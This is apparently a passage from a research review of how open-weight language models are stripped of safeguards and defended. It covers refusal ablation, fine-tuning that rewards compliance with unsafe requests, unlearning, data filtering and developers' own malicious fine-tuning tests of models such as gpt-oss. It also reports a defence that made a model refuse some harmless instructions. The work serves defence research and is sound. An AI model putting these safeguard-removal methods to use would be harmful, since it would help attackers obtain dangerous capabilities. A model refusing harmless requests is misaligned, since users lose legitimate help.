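### Attacks without training, and a proposed repair

In all of these tests, the attacker fine-tunes the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) instead tests known methods that involve no training, including refusal ablation, on models defended with TAR or SEAM. Without these attacks, the models answered fewer than 10% of harmful requests, except for one TAR model that answered 29% in one test. With them, the models answered between 16% and 96%. The paper's explanation is that the models still had the knowledge from pretraining,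 so a defence against learning it later was little help.

Kuo and colleagues propose a repair called abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART, which applies the idea of rehearsal to refusal ablation. At each round of training, they suppress the model's refusals by editing a copy of it. They then calculate which change would make the edited copy worse at producing harmful answers, and apply that change to the original weights. A developer can add ART to another defence. They tested several combinations on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

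| Defence | Harmful requests answered after fine-tuning | After refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

On its own, ART reduced ablation's success rate by 34 points but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combined with TAR, it gave some protection against both, but ablation still worked on two requests in three. The fine-tuning column may understate SEAM's protection, because the share of requests answered doesn't show how much general ability the model lost. ART can also make a model overcautious. A small Gemma model that had refused no harmless instructions refused 11% of them after ART.

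Kuo and colleagues conclude that a robust defence will have to remove harmful knowledge, because refusals are too easy to suppress. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that testing should be broader, because people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or hidden states at much lower cost than retraining it.

### What a claim of resistance has to state

A defence's test results depend first on the attacker's budget, because a defence that holds for 500 fine-tuning steps may fail by 1,000. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that designers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 10,000 steps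 on a relatively small model cost about $200. At that rate, 500 steps would cost $10. Reporting results throughout an attack is more informative than reporting them at one stopping point, because readers can then judge the defence against a budget they choose. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, monitors a model throughout fine-tuning and reduces the result to a single number for comparison.

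Anyone who claims that a model resists later fine-tuning also has to list the attacks tested. They should report how many times the testers repeated each one, whether they searched for good settings, and whether they tried methods other than fine-tuning. The worst result matters more than the average, because an attacker can choose the method that works.

TAR also reduces a model's general ability, though estimates of the loss vary widely. Its designers measured a drop of 10.6 points on their general exam. Kuo and colleagues trained their own version on a newer Llama model, and its MMLU score fell from 68.0% to 47.4%. Hossain and colleagues found a drop of about 27 points on MMLU-Pro. Few people would choose a model with losses like these over an unprotected one of the same size, and the defence is of no use if users and attackers both download a different model.

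Finally, a claim has to cover harmless fine-tuning, which is a large part of the reason for releasing weights. Tamirisa and colleagues trained their biosecurity-protected model on economics texts. Its score on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But economics is far from biology, and they warn that a user whose data happens to contain some of the restricted material may end up with a model that performs badly at everything. A laboratory training a model on its own biology papers would run that risk, and so might a company training a content filter on examples of abuse, if the model has a self-destructing defence against such text.

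The best-supported claim for TAR is that it keeps an 8-billion-weight model's average score near chance in two of the three hazardous fields, and ten points above chance in biosecurity, through about 500 steps of most fine-tuning attacks. TAR also substantially reduces the model's general ability and protects refusals much less effectively. Nobody has shown that its protection would hold for the largest open models. The Effective Altruism Forum essay's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed to break a defence changes with a model's size.

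## From 2024: keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Fine-tuning easily removes refusals because the withheld information is usually still in the model's weights. If the model never learned the information, the trainer has to supply it, and training on one fact does little to reveal an unrelated one. A gap in a model's knowledge should therefore survive much more fine-tuning than a refusal, as long as the information is actually absent from the weights.

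Developers can try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning, or stop the model from acquiring it during pretraining. Unlearning takes much less compute because it doesn't require retraining the model from scratch.

### Hidden or removed

One common unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains a model to scramble its hidden states on text about an unwanted subject and leave them unchanged on other text. The model then does badly on questions about the subject, but a low score doesn't show whether the training removed the knowledge or only made it hard to reach.

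Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test for this. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning removes this fact completely, the resulting weights give no hint whether the right answer was 1948 or 1949. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

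where θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Deeb and Roger estimate this with an attack. They could not simply retrain the model on the unlearned facts and then ask about them, because the retraining might have taught it those facts again. Instead they split the facts at random into a training set, T, and a test set, V, using facts that give almost no clue to one another, such as the years of unconnected events. They fine-tune the model on T and ask it about V. Someone who memorises the dates of 600 events can't work out the date of another. If the model's answers on V improve anyway, the knowledge was still in the weights, and training on T only made it accessible again. They measure this as

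recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining)

They applied three unlearning methods to the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. These were RMU, a method that raises the model's loss on the unwanted text, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. The facts came from lists of twentieth-century events, academic exam questions and a version of the WMDP benchmark without overlapping questions. They used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. When unlearning had reduced accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% for knowledge the model had learned in pretraining. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on other subjects to 25%, retraining recovered much of the knowledge of dates.

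The results were different for facts the researchers had added. They fine-tuned the model on random birthdays and then had it unlearn them, and two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31% after the same retraining, so these two methods had probably removed most of what the model had learned. Testing unlearning on recently added facts can therefore make it look more effective than it is.

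A high recovery rate shows that knowledge was hidden, but some may also remain when the rate is low. Deeb and Roger note that each fact might be hidden in a different part of the network, so that recovering some would not expose the rest. Their test also needs separate facts, so it can't be used for a skill such as programming.

### Filtering the training text

Deeb and Roger considered filtering impractical because pretraining datasets are so large. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) showed that filtering could add less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats.

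Their filter starts with a list of key terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data without further checks. This test takes little computation and clears more than 90% of documents. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, checks the rest and flags those to remove. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the model.

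The team compared two versions of the filter. The stronger one skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The weaker one was identical in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. All the models trained on a total of 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones saw more of the remaining material.

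O'Brien and colleagues had to repair the biology part of WMDP before using it to measure what the models had learned, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, far above chance. They built one test from 868 questions that at least one of three other models failed to guess from the answer options alone. A second test, with 1,076 questions, presented each option separately and compared the probabilities the model gave them. The filtered models scored at about chance on this second test. The team found no loss of ability on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

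They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text close to the filtered subject, over about 10,000 steps. Each attack took around 17 hours on two graphics chips. The filtered models resisted throughout, and the team estimates that they were more than ten times as resistant as models with the best defences added after pretraining. TAR, discussed in the previous section, held consistently for only about 500 steps, but O'Brien and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a finished model's hidden states on harmful text.

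O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a better attack might succeed sooner. Their models were also weak by current standards. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original WMDP biology questions. They tested only factual knowledge, not the ability to help with a real project.

They also tried adding false information to the training text, on the theory that a model that had learned falsehoods would be harder to correct than one that had learned nothing about the subject. This failed, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even wrong biology made the models better at picking answers that sounded right.

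### Information in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A user can therefore supply the missing knowledge without any training, by pasting in documents or connecting the model to a search tool.

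Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the supplied text, and combining circuit breaking with filtering gave better protection overall. But no model withstood being fine-tuned and then given the abstract along with the questions.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model relying on a search tool offers limited extra help, because the user could search directly. This is convincing when the user needs a single fact, but weaker when the user needs to understand and combine many technical papers, because a capable model could do that for someone who could not.

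The same property could be useful on a closed model, because a provider could offer a filtered model to everyone and connect it to a restricted database for approved researchers.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering depends on labelling documents correctly. A strict filter catches dangerous passages that a lenient one would miss, but it also removes useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien's biology classifier caught 98% of the target text, but that only 44% of what it flagged was target text. The paper's method, developed at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, keeps all the text and controls where the model stores what it learns.

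The method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Let θ_forget be the weights in this part and θ_retain all the others. When an example carries the subject's label, the training procedure calculates changes for every weight but applies only those to the reserved part:

∇θ = {∇θ_forget, 0}

The procedure switches the reserved part off during training on text labelled as safe, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Unlabelled text trains the whole network in the usual way. After training, the developer sets θ_forget to zero, which deletes whatever that part has learned.

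This can work even when some labels are missing. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a model of 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then deleting the part reserved for Spanish. In one run they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After the deletion, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

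In a more realistic test, the team trained models of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. They compared their method with RMU and two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They then fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the articles.

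| How the developer withheld biology | Fine-tuning steps to recover it | Biology text used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after training | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million tokens |

The unfiltered training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology after filtering or masking therefore took roughly two-thirds as much biology text as the original model had seen, but less than a tenth as much after RMU. This fits Deeb and Roger's finding that unlearning mostly hides knowledge.

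Selective gradient masking resisted relearning no better than the strict filter did, but the model kept more of its knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment. It needed about 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. The models were thousands of times smaller than the largest open ones, and the team measured only how well they predicted text, because models this small can't get meaningful scores on tests such as WMDP.

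This method produces two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. It describes a model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp, which a provider can switch on in any combination. A developer releasing the weights publicly would have to delete the sensitive modules first, since anyone with the file could switch them on.

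Many large open models are mixtures of experts, which contain parts called experts and use only some of them to process each token. Shilov and colleagues used a simpler design. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies their idea to mixtures of experts by moving hazardous knowledge into experts that the developer can remove.

### Evo 2

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences instead of text. It can predict the effects of genetic changes and generate new sequences. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, from its training data so that the released model would not help people design dangerous viruses. Two teams have since measured how much of the missing ability fine-tuning restores.

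In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested a fine-tuned version of Evo 2 on a prediction task relevant to misuse. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The released model did no better than guessing. The fine-tuned version scored 0.59, while a specialist tool built for the task scored 0.8. Fine-tuning also made the model slightly better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen, but its advantage over a control model fine-tuned on harmless data was not statistically significant.

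Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested a broader set of prediction tasks and found that fine-tuning raised the average correlation between Evo 2's predictions and laboratory measurements from 0.034 to 0.164. A perfect ranking would score 1, so the fine-tuned model was still poor at these tasks, but it scored close to a comparable model whose developers had excluded nothing. Fine-tuning thus recovered much of what the exclusion had withheld, though the exclusion had withheld little. Wei and colleagues also found relevant information in the released model before any fine-tuning, so leaving out the genomes had not kept out all knowledge of the subject.

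The improvement carried over well to close relatives of the training material and much less to distant ones. Both teams tested prediction, and neither showed that a fine-tuned Evo 2 could design a working virus. Black and colleagues may have underestimated how much capability fine-tuning can recover, because limited computing power forced them to use a version of the model that processes much shorter sequences.

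Excluding genomes from Evo 2's training data seems to have given much weaker protection than the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, though the two kinds of model are hard to compare. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering lasts better when it covers a whole field of science or engineering than when it covers only a niche within one. The rest of Evo 2's training data may have taught it general patterns that also apply to the excluded genomes, leaving less for fine-tuning to add.

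### Would it work on the largest models?

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on scale. The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for a dangerous field, while keeping biology. They labelled individual tokens instead of discarding whole documents, so they could remove a medical passage and keep the rest of a useful document. The models either weren't trained to predict the medical tokens or saw a blank marker in their place.

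They measured the effect as a slowdown in training:

slowdown = C / C₀

C is the computation used to train the filtered model, and C₀ is the computation needed to train an unfiltered model to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token replacement. The slowdown increased with model size for both methods. The largest token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on other subjects.

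The 7,000 figure doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much computing, because fine-tuning can concentrate on medical text, which was only a small part of the original data. When Rathi and Radford attacked the models by fine-tuning, filtering was about ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method. O'Brien and colleagues got a similar result in a different subject with a different filter.

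The trend with model size is encouraging, but Kimi K2.5, the open model behind Cursor's Composer 2, has more than 500 times as many weights as Rathi and Radford's largest model. Bigger models also tend to learn more from each example. Shilov and colleagues cite research on deliberately corrupted training data, which found that the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of dangerous knowledge, a filter that misses a fixed share of the text will become less effective as datasets grow. Rathi and Radford found that developers can partly compensate for an inaccurate filter by removing more text, though this also removes more useful material.

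*DETER* (2026) reports that Rathi and Radford found token filtering to be weaker when it starts later in pretraining. The paper itself proposes suppressing a subject while pretraining is under way.

Little is known about filtering in released models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all mentioned filtering their pretraining data for safety, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. In the best-documented case, gpt-oss, OpenAI removed some of the biology data, with little apparent effect. Casper and colleagues conclude that whether filtering works may depend on the details of the filter, which outsiders usually can't examine. The results from small research models therefore don't show that any particular released model lacks dangerous knowledge.

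### Dual-use subjects and skills

Even an accurate filter removes knowledge that has good uses. Making vaccines requires some of the same knowledge as making biological weapons, and Black and colleagues warn that weakening a model's understanding of viruses could slow vaccine design in a pandemic. Token-level filtering reduces accidental losses in neighbouring subjects, but it can't help when a legitimate user and an attacker want the same fact. The developer must then keep the fact for both, remove it for both, or offer a separate model to approved users.

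Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that filtering can remove a scientific fact because the fact is precise and appears in only a few documents. A tendency to insult people or comply with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge, and a model can learn it from many kinds of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering appears more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

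Hacking is a harder case because it takes skill as well as knowledge. Developers could remove descriptions of particular attacks, but finding a flaw in a program also takes general programming ability, which they deliberately train. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open problem. A third party might also rebuild the skill without the missing text, through reinforcement learning on practice tasks that a computer can grade. Filtering therefore probably protects less against hacking than against misuse that depends on scarce scientific facts.

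### What an attacker still needs

O'Brien and colleagues don't regard 10,000 steps as a large obstacle in itself, because anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the equipment and expertise to run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to get. Building the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, even though these are only a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. They estimate a useful fine-tuning set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert work. But they say nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the harm a model can do after training on it.

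This obstacle is much lower when the missing data are public and well organised, as with Evo 2. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that excluding data slows or deters attackers in such cases but does not block them. It also warns that language models can now help people remove these safeguards, which reduces the technical skill required.

An attacker who collects the right documents may be able to put them in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning is more useful when the material is too long for the prompt, or when the task requires the model to have learned a field thoroughly. Either way, the attacker has to know which material matters and recognise when it is wrong. Filtering is probably most effective against people who would have relied on the model for that judgement.

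## From August 2025: developers fine-tune their own models for misuse before release

A developer can't know how well an attacker will fine-tune an open model, but it can try the attack itself before releasing the weights. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer trains its own model for misuse and measures how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI ran this test, which it calls malicious fine-tuning, on gpt-oss-120b and published the results with the model on 5 August 2025.

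Until August 2025, developers of open models had mostly reported how their models behaved as shipped. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reviewed what three of them had disclosed. Meta reported assessing its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but did not disclose its methods or results. Alibaba reported that Qwen-2.5 seldom complied with requests related to crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for its models. To the FAR.AI team's knowledge, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tried to remove their models' safeguards before testing.

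OpenAI asked whether a capable attacker could train gpt-oss-120b to the High level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a High model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It tested biology and cybersecurity but did not fine-tune for the framework's third area, AI self-improvement, where it judged the model far from High and thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

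### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning infrastructure and the ability to collect specialised data. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could spend millions of dollars on computing, thousands of times what the 2023 studies spent on removing refusals. The team notes that assembling some of its biology data took more expertise than a novice probably has. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit for novices than to a prediction of what they would achieve.

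To remove refusals, the team used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. To raise the model's skill, the team continued the reinforcement learning on biology or cybersecurity tasks, with the training system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. The team did not release the resulting models.

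### Biology

For biology, the team trained the model to search the web while working on problems from public, internal and synthetic datasets. They gave it extra practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures because early experiments showed that it was furthest behind human experts on that task.

The team compared the tuned model with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that had no refusals, and with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It used four tests of its own:

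| Test | Expert score | Tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about biological threats | 20% | above | below | no clear difference |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for a group's most common answer | between the two | one point above | about level with Kimi K2 |
| Correcting published laboratory procedures | 54% | below | below | slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
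| Correcting unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | below | below | clearly above |

The one-point lead over o3 means little. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, and in OpenAI's model card, which covers the released version, o3 ranks first on that test too.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. SecureBio also gave the model design tasks and probed it by hand, and concluded that it was less reliable than o3 and had less depth. Most of OpenAI's own tests and SecureBio's overall judgement therefore support the claim that tuned gpt-oss stayed below o3, but the average of SecureBio's four tests does not.

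Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool, so the training mainly let the model use abilities it already had and helped it look things up. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model brought no further improvement.

In most of these comparisons, the other open models had neither web access nor fine-tuning for misuse, so the team also compared them with the released gpt-oss without browsing. On most tests, at least one of the other models already scored about as well as gpt-oss. The team concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not advance them significantly.

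### Cybersecurity

In the cybersecurity arm, the team trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, security exercises in which the player exploits a weakness to recover a hidden piece of text. The team kept the professional-level challenges for testing and also used five simulated computer networks, where the model had to carry out a whole operation step by step.

The training made little difference. The score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and ended three points below o3's. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the network exercises without hints.

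Gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so the anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove. Browsing also helped little. Even after training with the browsing tool, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts, and it found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general problems with long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up too early on approaches that were working. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more security exercises added little, because gpt-oss had already had so much training in these general skills.

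Supervised fine-tuning did not help either, whether the team trained gpt-oss on successful solutions by a forerunner of o3 or on the same solutions after gpt-oss had reworded them in its own style. Greenblatt and colleagues had restored most of a deliberately hidden skill with a few good demonstrations, so one plausible explanation is that gpt-oss had little hidden hacking skill to restore. But the result comes from one model and one modest set of solutions, so it doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning can never teach hacking.

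An attacker can also simply let the model try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated the share of challenges solved in at least one of *k* attempts with

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where *p* is the chance of success in one attempt and α allows for the fact that a model tends to fail repeatedly in the same way. If α is 1, every attempt is independent. If α were 0.5, to take an invented value, 367 attempts would be worth only about 19 independent ones. Fitting the formula to their results, the team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine might be able to afford that many. Against a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

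### Weaknesses of the test

OpenAI designed this test, ran it, set the threshold and decided to release the model. Its own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field. The comparison with o3 is reassuring only because OpenAI had also judged o3 to be below High. The margin in biology was also small in terms of time, since OpenAI had begun treating its ChatGPT Agent as High a few weeks earlier.

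Outside reviewers had some influence on the method, but OpenAI alone decided what result would have stopped the release. SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang read a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the method, and questioned the team for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It added the test on unpublished laboratory procedures and more training data on correcting procedures. It declined to apply stronger scaffolding to every evaluation because it expected little further gain.

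Someone else might also get more out of the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were fairly small and left out important skills. For example, the security exercises included no flaws in real software that its makers didn't already know about. The team gave the model only simple tools and did not continue its pretraining, which might have restored knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. Cursor did continue the pretraining of Kimi K2.5 when it built Composer 2, so a well-funded third party can go beyond the training OpenAI tried.

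The study did not fine-tune the rival open models, so it understated how dangerous they could become and exaggerated any lead that tuned gpt-oss had over them. This strengthens the finding that gpt-oss added little, but it also means that the study measured the worst case only for gpt-oss.

The models in that comparison are now far behind the best open ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI found the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as good at cybersecurity as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute reports that GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four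 to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

These newer models are also a better starting point for an attacker, so the finding that fine-tuning did not raise gpt-oss's capabilities past o3's doesn't show what the same training would do for GLM-5.2. Wallace and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. They warned that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level without any single one adding much, so they asked developers to consider a release's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what is already available. They also expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace.

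### Measuring the gap

OpenAI's test took specialist staff and a large computing budget. Dombrowski and colleagues had published a cheaper method a few weeks earlier, with free software for applying it. The method compares a model's effective dangerous capability, meaning its ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests, before and after someone removes its safeguards. They call the difference the safety gap.

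Measuring this directly would require a set of truly dangerous questions with expert answers, which would itself be risky to publish. The team instead measured knowledge and willingness separately and multiplied them:

E = a × c

G = E_after − E_before

Here *a* is the model's accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP, and *c* is the share of openly harmful requests it complies with. *E* is the effective dangerous capability and *G* is the safety gap. For each WMDP question, the software takes whichever of the four options the model assigns the highest probability, rather than having the model write an answer, so that refusals don't lower the accuracy score.

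A hypothetical model has an accuracy of 0.6 and, as released, complies with 10% of harmful requests, so its effective dangerous capability is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. After fine-tuning, it complies with 95% of them, and its effective dangerous capability rises to 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The safety gap is the difference, 0.51, even though the model has learned nothing new about the subject.

Dombrowski and colleagues applied this to five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They also tried refusal ablation on all but the largest model, which was too big for their software to modify. They then asked the models 283 questions about biological weapons. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% and the modified ones with as many as 95%, but Llama 3.3 70B complied much more often than the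 others even before modification.

Accuracy on the biology part of WMDP rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely affected it. The gap grew with size because removing refusals exposed more knowledge in the larger models. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both cases, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest. The original models' scores stayed below 0.05 at nearly every size, so a developer who tested only those models would have seen almost no increase in danger. The team found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models.

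The measure is crude because it does not correct for guessing. A model that complied with every request but guessed at random on WMDP would still score about 0.25. Correcting for guessing turns accuracies of 55% and 85% into 40% and 80%, which suggests a larger gap between small and large models than the uncorrected figures do. The multiplication also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on WMDP's harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues say the result will be too high if the model is less accurate on the dangerous ones.

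The method also does not account for damage done by the fine-tuning. On harmless trivia questions, the fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, though larger models lost less. Refusal ablation caused almost no such loss. A multiple-choice test would not have shown this difference, which matters to anyone who wants detailed written answers from the modified model.

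The safety gap also covers only part of what OpenAI tested. Dombrowski and colleagues trained the models to comply but did not train them to be better at biology or hacking. Their result estimates what an attacker gains by removing refusals. An attacker who can also improve the model's skills may gain more.

### The open releases of 2026

Thinking Machines Lab followed OpenAI's example with Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights, and the smaller Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity tasks. It found that they gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open models. The *Inkling Model Card*, dated 15 July 2026, also mentions tests of "refusal-suppressed variants"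 and concludes that Inkling adds no material risk beyond what other open models already pose.

The company published no scores for the fine-tuned versions, so outsiders can't tell how close the comparison was. It describes training the models to comply, but not to be more skilled in the dangerous fields, which was the more demanding half of OpenAI's test. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI on weapons and cybersecurity. They reported no capability that would meaningfully increase risk beyond what existing open models allow, but it is unclear whether any tested the fine-tuned versions.

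GLM-5.2 shows why a small safety gap can be a bad sign. The non-profit SaferAI gave it offensive cybersecurity tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of them. If a model already complies with everything, removing its safeguards changes nothing, so the gap is zero however dangerous the model is. The score after removal is therefore a better guide to the risk than the gap. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, but only against manipulative prompts, not fine-tuning.

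Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had its next version, GLM-5.3, practise cybersecurity tasks in controlled environments specifically to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. Z.ai thus did some of an attacker's work as part of ordinary development. OpenAI gave gpt-oss similar training in its cybersecurity test, but Z.ai trained a stronger model and then released the result. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real vulnerabilities into working attacks, it ranked third among the models Z.ai tested, behind those two.

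Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. It released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It is unclear whether that evaluation included a version fine-tuned for misuse. The published scores are for the model as Z.ai trained it, so someone who trained it further could score at least as high.

| Open-weight release | Test of a version fine-tuned for misuse | Result |
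|---|---|---|
| Inkling and Inkling-Small (Thinking Machines Lab) | yes, by the developer | no new help with dangerous tasks; no scores published |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | not established | – |
| Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | not established | – |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | not established | – |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | not established | – |

Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its size as 30 billion weights and recommends it for people who want to run a model on their own machines. In 2024, removing the refusals from a Llama model more than twice that size cost less than $2.50, so removing Muse Glimmer's would probably cost far less than the budget OpenAI assumed. Making the model better at a dangerous task would cost more, and finding out how much better it could become would require a test like OpenAI's.

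## 2025 and 2026: modified models in circulation and the evidence of harm

By 2025, third parties had published thousands of modified models, mostly on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. Two academic studies counted them that year, and journalists, a security company and a counter-terrorism organisation published further counts in 2026. The totals range from about 3,500 to more than 29,000, largely because the counts covered different things.

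### The academic counts

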